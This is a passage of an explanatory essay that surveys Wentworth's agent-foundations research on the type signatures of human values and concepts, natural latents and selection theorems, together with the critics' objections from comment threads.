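Observing people's behavior can also miss some of what they value. Suppose someone's utility is the sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ), where each X is one person's happiness. If a choice affects only X₃, they can compare the values of f(X₃) under each option and ignore the rest of the sum. This explains how people can value the happiness of strangers they never think about, but their choices may never reveal how much they value it.

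An AI trying to help a human therefore faces a problem whichever model of the world it uses. The human's model may predict badly, and a better model may lack the variables that the human's values depend on. Hubinger and Xu describe the same problem within a single mind. Alice's utility function rates three-dimensional states of the world, and then she learns that the world has four dimensions. Her function is not defined for four-dimensional states, so she has to work out what to value in light of the discovery.

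One reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* called the question important but "not that novel", citing earlier work on agents that change their picture of the world. The reviewer thought Wentworth had overlooked that people learn, so a person has many hypotheses about the world rather than one fixed model. The reviewer proposed that a person's rewards depend on a loose, permanent model, and that each hypothesis comes with a map ι from its states to the states of that model. If r is the reward function on the permanent model, the reward in a hypothesis is r(ι(s)) for each state s. This has the same form as U(g(w)), with the translation built into every hypothesis. It might handle ghosts, provided the permanent model includes a state with no ghosts. But the proposal doesn't provide a way to find the permanent model that a real person uses.

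### The data structure of a concept

To look for a translation into someone's model, we need to know what kind of thing the model contains. In *The Pragmascope Idea* (2022), Wentworth proposed a device to measure this, the pragmascope, named after the Greek word for "thing". It would probably be a computer program. It would take a trained neural network, and perhaps the network's data or environment, and return a data structure representing the "things" the network had learned to recognize.

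Wentworth compares the pragmascope to a thermometer, which is useful because a single number for each object predicts which of two touching objects will cool down. This works only because heat flows in a consistent order. If it always flowed from red objects to blue ones, from blue to green, and from green to red, no assignment of numbers could predict it, because red would need a higher number than blue, blue than green, and green than red. The pragmascope needs a similar regularity, and Wentworth's candidate is that many different kinds of mind, trained on the same environment, come to use the same summaries of it, or subsets of them.

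He answered "I don't know yet" to the question of what data structure the device should output. He planned to find out by looking inside trained networks, and he reported two early attempts in the comments. In the first, he tried to match the most sensitive directions of change in two networks trained on the same data. When he tested this on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, a handful of images that the network got wrong or barely got right dominated the results.

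The other attempt used networks that generate images. He found inputs for which two of them produced nearly the same picture, and roughly the same small changes to that picture were possible in both networks. This mildly supports the idea of shared summaries, but Wentworth called it "rough heuristic testing" and said it revealed little about how the networks work inside.

The theory has since made more progress on which information a concept should contain. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), from Wentworth's yearly series on his research plans, explains this with a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds. If each collision multiplied the error by ten, an error of one part in a trillion would become as large as the speed itself after twelve collisions. Soon almost nothing about the starting arrangement helps to predict the gas except the total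 energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, which the collisions don't change. This holds for a human observer, an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas.

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell generalize this with natural latents. A natural latent is a variable that at least approximately meets two conditions. It is redundant, meaning we can work it out from many different parts of the system. It also mediates between the parts, meaning once we know it, one part gives no further information about another. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and a latent Λ, mediation means P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

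In a gas at equilibrium, temperature and density are redundant, because any sizeable region gives roughly the same values for both. They also mediate between the left and right halves, because once we know both, one half gives almost no further information about the other. Density alone is redundant but doesn't mediate, because a hot left half still suggests a hot right half. If we add the speed of one particular molecule to temperature and density, the three together still mediate but are no longer redundant, because most regions give no information about that molecule. A variable that meets both conditions captures all the information that spreads through the system.

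The theory doesn't determine how to represent this information. Celsius and Fahrenheit contain the same information about a gas, so any test based on information alone accepts both. The theory also doesn't provide the laws that connect the variables, so it might pick out pressure, volume and temperature but not the equation relating them. Wentworth also wants to know why so many technical descriptions, from circuits to dependency graphs, are diagrams of boxes and lines. If this format suits the world, it could be part of the signature of a concept. A commenter suggested that it suits human limits instead. A diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C would have too many arrows for anyone to follow, so nobody draws one.

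Wentworth hopes that trained networks will help with representation. He wants to find general laws for how patterns in data end up inside a network, without knowing the patterns beforehand, and then infer the type signature of abstractions from networks trained on the real world. This reverses the usual order, since researchers would study a mechanism to learn the signature. In 2022 he considered the core theory of abstraction about 80% finished, but in the 2025 update he described this part of the work as wide open.

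Even if it succeeds, it may miss some of the concepts that matter most for human values. One commenter on the update expects the concepts of "love" and "humor" to depend on how human minds work, in which case an AI with a different design may not form them.

### Values as inferred sources of reward

In January 2025, Wentworth published an account that treats values as latent variables, which the brain infers from rewards. The brain tries to explain its reward signals as noisy effects of how valuable things in the world are. If rewards keep turning up around sports cars, and nothing else the person values explains them, the brain concludes that sports cars are valuable.

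This account allows people to be wrong about their own values. Someone who says "I thought I wanted that, but I didn't" has corrected an estimate of their values. The account also explains how someone can find heroin rewarding without valuing it, since they can conclude that the drug is interfering with the reward signal. Wentworth stresses that the account is a testable claim about brains, and that if it is badly wrong, "human values" in his sense may not refer to anything.

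Steven Byrnes, whose *Valence series* (2023) is about the brain signal that determines whether a thought leads to action, objected in the comments that this describes desires, not values. People desire to scratch an itchy nose but wouldn't usually say they value it. Wentworth replied that scratching it is a small value, and that a well-aligned AI would see that the nose got scratched, all else being equal. Byrnes answered that he would be equally happy for the AI to remove the itch, but that someone who wants children would not accept an AI that removed that desire.

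Byrnes thinks people value something when they are drawn both to the thing and to the idea of themselves doing it. Someone who stays in bed after the alarm likes the pillow but not the thought of being a person who stays in bed. Wentworth agreed that this kind of reflection is central to values and thought his account could explain it. On his account, the brain expects a real value to make both the act and the thought of it rewarding, so when only one is rewarding, it treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the rewards.

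Byrnes had more success when he asked which part of the account connects to decisions. Wentworth had assumed that people act on their estimated values. But people sometimes knowingly act against their values, so something else must drive those actions. Wentworth tentatively changed his mind. The account still covers what values take as input and what they explain, but no longer has a direct arrow from values to action.

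### Whether a language model can be aligned

In the same January 2025 essay, Wentworth argues that a language model, in general, isn't the kind of thing that can be aligned or unaligned. Someone first has to specify how it connects to the world, for example through sensors and motors or through a human user. Asking whether a model is aligned without this input is like asking how far Paris is without giving a starting point. With the input specified, we can ask whether the goal given to the model matches human values, and whether its effects on the world match that goal. The answers may change when the same model is part of a different system.

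Wentworth doesn't know the type signature of a goal, but he is sure it isn't natural language. A request to light a candle is text, but the goal behind it includes not burning down the house. Something has to translate the text into the goal, and whether a system is aligned depends heavily on that translation.

A commenter replied that training leaves a model with tendencies of its own, which may affect its behaviour across many uses. If so, it makes sense to ask how aligned the model is. Wentworth allows for one such case in his essay, a planner advanced enough to work out how it is connected to the world and pursue the same ends through any connection. He didn't think this was very relevant to AI at the time.

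The commenter's point doesn't require a planner like that. "How far is the Moon?" leaves out the starting point, as the question about Paris does, but the omission matters little because the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres from anywhere on Earth. The question of whether a model is aligned is more like the Moon question the less the model's behaviour varies between uses. In the persona selection model (Anthropic, 2026), a language model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI assistant behaves. To the extent that those traits stay the same between uses, people can reasonably call the model aligned or unaligned without specifying the rest of the system.

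## Whether the signature can come first

Anyone who asks for the type signature first has to choose it without knowing the mechanism. In the comments on *Selection Theorems*, Charlie Steiner asked what stops him from choosing one that suits his purpose. He sometimes wants to model people as believing propositions, sometimes as assigning probabilities, and sometimes as moving between contexts.

Steiner also thought the standard theories make assumptions that suit us poorly. The decision theorist Leonard Savage assumed that if two actions are available, so is any action that gives the results of one in some states of the world and of the other in the rest. On this assumption, someone who can carry an umbrella or leave it at home can also carry it only on days when it will rain. Real people can't do this unless they know whether it will rain, and Steiner wanted a model that allows for limits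 on which actions people consider.

Wentworth replied that the system being modelled restricts the choice, so "we don't get to arbitrarily choose the type signature". His example was someone who wants a forecasting model to report a single estimate with a margin of error, which is misleading if the forecast has several separate peaks. Suppose a shop will get either 0 or 10 orders tomorrow, with equal probability. The average is 5, but it can't get 5 orders.

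This seems right, but the shop also shows that Steiner has a point. If the owner wants to know how much to stock for the next hundred days, 5 orders a day is the right number. A signature that turns a forecast into one number works for that purpose, but not for planning tomorrow. The purpose therefore helps to determine the signature, but which purposes a given signature can serve depends on the system.

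Steiner then added his own example, in which a programmer labels some of a model's parameters "world model" and others "preferences" but trains the model only to make accurate predictions. Nothing in this training makes the parameters match their labels. Steiner's solution was to fit the model with a different trade-off between error and complexity. He would change the mechanism to get the signature he wants, whereas Wentworth would look for the signature the system already has.

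*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay by a newcomer to Wentworth's research, agrees with him. It argues that the environment contains the structure, so effective minds should divide it up in similar ways. But it adds that this depends on the environment a mind has observed. Language models have mostly observed text, not the physical world, so they may not have formed the same concepts as people.

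If Wentworth is right, a signature proposed at the start is a conjecture, and researchers need a way to test it.

### Testing a signature with selection theorems

Wentworth's proposed test is to prove which signatures a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. The Kelly criterion is a simple example. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and gamblers can repeatedly bet any fraction of their money on heads at even odds. Betting everything maximizes expected wealth, which grows by 20% per bet, but a single tails ruins the gambler, and the chance of surviving 20 bets is about 1 in 27,000. Betting a fifth of one's money each time maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth and gives the highest long-run growth rate, about 2% per bet. Over time, the gamblers who bet closest to this fraction will end up with nearly all the money, whatever their reasons.

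The coherence theorems are about which strategies dominate others. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some. The theorems don't cover selection, so to conclude that evolution or training will produce utility maximizers, we also have to assume that the process can find the better strategy and will favour it.

*Selection Theorems* notes that such theorems usually assume part of the signature and derive the rest. For the coherence theorems, the division is roughly as follows.

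| Question | Assumed | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Preferences are complete, never change, and don't depend on the agent's past | A probability distribution and a utility function |
| Interfaces | The environment offers bets with specified outcomes, usually including something like money | Both functions take bet outcomes, observations update the distribution, and actions maximize expected utility |
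| Embedding | The agent affects the world only through its bets | The agent behaves as if it had these two functions, whatever is inside it |

The assumptions about preferences matter a great deal. Take the earlier example of a person with one part that wants money and another that wants free time, and suppose this person changes jobs only if neither part loses. They won't exchange a job that scores (3, 1) for one that scores (1, 3), or the reverse. With a single utility function, the two jobs would have to be equally good, so improving the first to (3.5, 1.5) would make it better than the second. But the person in the (1, 3) job still won't move, because their free time would fall from 3 to 1.5.

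No single utility function fits these choices. Yet nobody can exploit this person through a series of job changes, because each change they accept leaves both parts at least as well off. Their choice depends on the job they already have, but the coherence theorems assume agents have no such internal state. Wentworth thinks hidden assumptions like this one are the main reason the theorems don't fit humans. He arrived at his idea of several utilities when he tried and failed to apply the theorems to financial markets. He argues that several utilities are the right signature for agents with internal state, and that selection should favour agents that never miss a chance to improve one utility without reducing another.

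The theorems therefore can't derive a signature without starting assumptions. A researcher who starts with bets and complete preferences gets a utility function, while one who allows internal state gets several. So the test is more useful for finding out what a proposed signature depends on than for showing that it is the only possible one.

In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can fully observe its environment and pursue a wide range of goals, including ones that take many steps. They prove that if the agent succeeds nearly as often as possible, an observer can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each result.

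A simplified version of the method shows how an observer can estimate an action's success rate from an agent's choices. Suppose the action works 70% of the time. The observer asks the agent to choose one of two goals for ten attempts: that the action works at most k times, or that it works more than k times. When k is 6, a competent agent chooses "more than 6", which happens about 65% of the time. When k is 7, it chooses "at most 7", which happens about 62% of the time. The observer can infer from this switch that the action works about 70% of the time. Longer goals give more precise estimates, but the method doesn't work for agents that pursue only immediate goals.

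This supports the conjecture that a capable agent has a world model, and it specifies the model's form as a table of probabilities. But it leaves the question of embedding open, because the observer recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices and the proof doesn't identify any part of the agent that stores them.

### Whether "agent" is the right object

DragonGod, the commenter who compared selection theorems to the lower bound on sorting, had a more basic doubt. DragonGod called the theorems the most promising approach in agent foundations, but was "quite unconvinced" that "agent" is the true name of the systems that matter. The main counterexample was base language models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further to act as assistants. We can describe anything as an agent in an environment, even a calculator, but describing a calculator this way doesn't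 help us predict what it will do.

In *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype*, DragonGod proposes replacing "agent foundations" with "foundations of intelligent systems", partly in the belief that a system can think well without wanting much. The review of *Selection Theorems* proposes theorems about "artifacts", meaning any products of an optimization process. Some would derive the kind of artifact that results from a given objective, and others would derive the kind of objective that produced a given artifact.

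This category is too broad. DragonGod's examples of artifacts include the human brain, the quicksort algorithm and the number 1.41421356237, which Newton's method produces when approximating the square root of 2. We probably can't learn much about any of them from a theorem that covers all three. Developers also now train many language models to carry out long tasks with tools, so the agent signature is more relevant to these models than it was to the base models DragonGod had in mind.

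Still, the objection shows a real weakness in naming the object first. If a researcher names the wrong object, carefully searching for its inputs and outputs won't reveal the mistake. Asking for the signature of a base model might reveal it, because the model takes text and returns probabilities for the next piece of text, and nothing in that signature is an action chosen for its consequences.

### What inputs and outputs leave out

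A commenter called aysja raised a different objection under Wentworth's January 2025 essay about alignment. Aysja agreed that there are true names to find but doubted that they would describe systems from the outside, by how they transform inputs into outputs. Many formal theories of intelligence start with an ideal agent that considers every possible world, and treat real minds as approximations to it. Aysja thought this was backwards, since intelligence is mainly about finding and using abstractions, which minds need because their resources are limited.

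A device with 300 yes-or-no sensors can receive 2³⁰⁰ different inputs, or about 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No device can store a separate response to each, so one that responds well has to group the inputs somehow. But a small program that groups them has the same signature as a table with a row for every input, even though such a table could never be built. The signature therefore leaves out the grouping, which is what aysja considers intelligent about the program.

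Another reader replied that they used to agree. They had thought the hard part, which the ideal theories skip, was getting a search to prefer simple hypotheses. They now think this is easy and that many search methods do it by default. They suspect that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. If so, the ideal theory is more informative than it looks, although the reader still thinks researchers need to understand abstraction.

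A third commenter doubted that a trained network does anything like this when it meets a new problem. There is a little evidence that it does. In the comments on *Agent foundations*, Cole Wyeth says he predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting data drawn from Solomonoff's distribution without special training, and that they apparently are. He calls the connection very loose. The evidence is also only about what the models predict, while aysja asked how they do it.

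Wentworth's wider definition of a type signature avoids part of the objection, since it includes the agent's internal data structures and how they relate to the physical system. But the theorems have so far established little about either. The coherence theorems and the result from Richens and colleagues are about behaviour. Wentworth's "gooder regulator" theorem does imply that a system contains an explicit Bayesian model of the world, but it assumes a causal diagram in which the system already has a separate part to hold the model.

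### Whether examples should come first

A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* accused Wentworth of jumping from a few particular cases to the most general principles, a mistake Francis Bacon had warned about. Bacon advised climbing gradually, through principles of middling generality. The commenter thought Wentworth's theory of natural latents lumps together very different things, such as one particular rigid object and a category like "tree", which linguists who study meaning teach beginners to distinguish.

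Another commenter agreed and went further, saying that Wentworth and Lorell understand some "extremely toy cases" a bit better and think they are close to a definitive theory. On this view, asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy. Many separate ideas contribute to a strong economy, so nobody expects a single formula for it. If concepts are like this, they may have no single signature either.

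Wentworth doesn't seem to have answered the charge in that discussion, but he says in the update that he gets feedback by checking how the mathematics applies to many ordinary physical systems. *Selection Theorems* also recommends starting with examples, by studying evolved agents in biology, economics and machine learning and then trying to generalize. One of its examples is that animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, which might be a special case of a theorem about agents. So he doesn't reject Bacon's advice in principle, and the dispute is about whether he has looked at enough cases.

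The newcomer who wrote about probabilistic models had the same complaint. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs and trees and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or beauty, although human values are a large part of why people care about the theory. It proposes a wider set of examples, to be used as programmers use a set of tests:

- balls in general, and one particular ball named Bluey
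- oranges
- a gas in a container
- dogs in general, and one particular dog named Fido
- monogamy
- consciousness

The list includes only nouns, and its author expects it to be far too short. Even the easy examples are hard to specify. In *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, the same author notes that a thrown ball moves through the air as a unit, as do many other objects. It is therefore unclear whether this fact belongs to the concept of a ball, whether an orange is a kind of ball or a kind of fruit, and whether the environment settles such questions.

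Examples can reveal missing inputs, as two readers' suggestions show. One reader proposed "honesty" and asked whether someone who sets a poisoned ant trap is being dishonest. The ants carry the poison home as food, so the trap deceives them, but most people wouldn't call it a lie. The reader explained that honesty applies to communication between agents, and we don't communicate with ants. If so, honesty takes a relationship as an input, along with a statement and the facts. Another reader suggested "chair", worrying that stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. That would make the sitter an input, since a doll's chair is no use to an adult.

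A researcher who considered only gases and trees could easily miss inputs like these. A rough signature can still come before the examples, because it helps the researcher decide which ones are worth trying. But checking a candidate signature against ordinary uses of the concept works well only if those uses are varied enough.

### Whether a signature would help with alignment

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth predicted that strong enough results of this kind would largely solve alignment's hardest problems. Rohin Shah, summarizing the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, asked how. He could see how the theorems might show that alignment happens by default, but not how they would solve the problem if it doesn't.

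Wentworth answered that the theorems could supply better assumptions for learning human values, since "we don't even understand what kind-of-thing we're trying to align AI with". He said they could also help researchers find unwanted agents inside trained systems, by showing when such agents are likely to arise and what to look for.

Shah changed his summary to include the point about human values. His opinion of the research was moderately favourable. He was more excited about studying particular routes to advanced AI, but thought this work would be more useful than other alignment research he had seen proposed. He also stressed that coherence arguments don't establish much without a further assumption, such as that there is a resource the agent wants only as a means to other things. He didn't expect a theorem to show that catastrophe follows merely from an agent being intelligent. About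 two years after the essay appeared, Thomas Kwa wrote that he valued its idea that coherence arguments should be arguments about selection. But he hadn't seen much research on selection theorems since, and wondered whether they were too hard for the field at that stage.

*We are confused about agency* questions whether the field needs a general account of agents. Its author, who works in agent foundations, is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word, because statistics, economics, game theory and other fields already share many powerful concepts. The essay compares agency to life. Living things share principles, such as evolution and inheritance through DNA, but use many different mechanisms, and no short theory covers them all. The essay recommends working on narrower puzzles, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

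A commenter objected that the current theory, expected utility maximization, has anomalies that point to a better one. The author replied that expected utility maximization works well for ideal agents, and that there may be no elegant theory for agents with limited resources. Another commenter argued that any such theory should turn into the ideal theory as the limits disappear. That requirement is reasonable, but as the author pointed out, it doesn't prove that a clean theory exists.

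The author also argued that alignment doesn't require understanding every agent, because it is often easier to design something that works predictably than to verify an arbitrary example. For instance, people can write programs they can prove correct, but they can't check every program others might write. This would help Steiner's approach, since the designer of an agent can choose its signature. It helps less with neural networks, because developers choose the architecture and the training but not the resulting internal structure.

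### Whether the theory needs experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Altair says he finds it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his current research. He believes the field already has enough information about agents but doesn't understand it. His model is the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before they built computers.

An anonymous critic answered that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that only testing theories against data shows which ones do. Altair had said that the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet. The critic replied that humans and current AI models do, and that a theory of agency should explain something about them. The critic added that we don't know how well the systems we want to align can be described as agents. DragonGod had raised the same doubt, which the critic treated as a question for experiments.

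The commenter aysja defended Altair's approach with a list of concepts that came largely from thinking, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The critic replied that the successful theories survived because scientists then tested them, fixed their flaws and threw out the other theories.

Altair's reply narrowed the disagreement. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with it. He intends to apply his theory once he has one, but after more than three years he is still at the stage before theorems and thinks he may need a few more. *Selection Theorems* is more favorable to experiments. It suggests checking existing theorems on real systems, and says this is most useful when the theorem fails.

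The comparison with computation also has a weakness. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computation in very different ways, and Turing proved the definitions equivalent. This was strong evidence, without any experiment, that they had found the right concept. Proposed signatures for agents haven't converged like this. For example, Garrabrant's (A → B) → A returns an action, while his Cartesian frames have no arrow that returns one.

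The critic's main example of theory without enough testing was Wentworth's claim that he had resolved his most pressing confusions about the type signature of human values. Wentworth did revise that account, though, after Byrnes raised an objection about how values connect to decisions. An ordinary observation about people changed his mind without an experiment. But ordinary observation is unlikely to settle whether the brain infers values from its reward signals.
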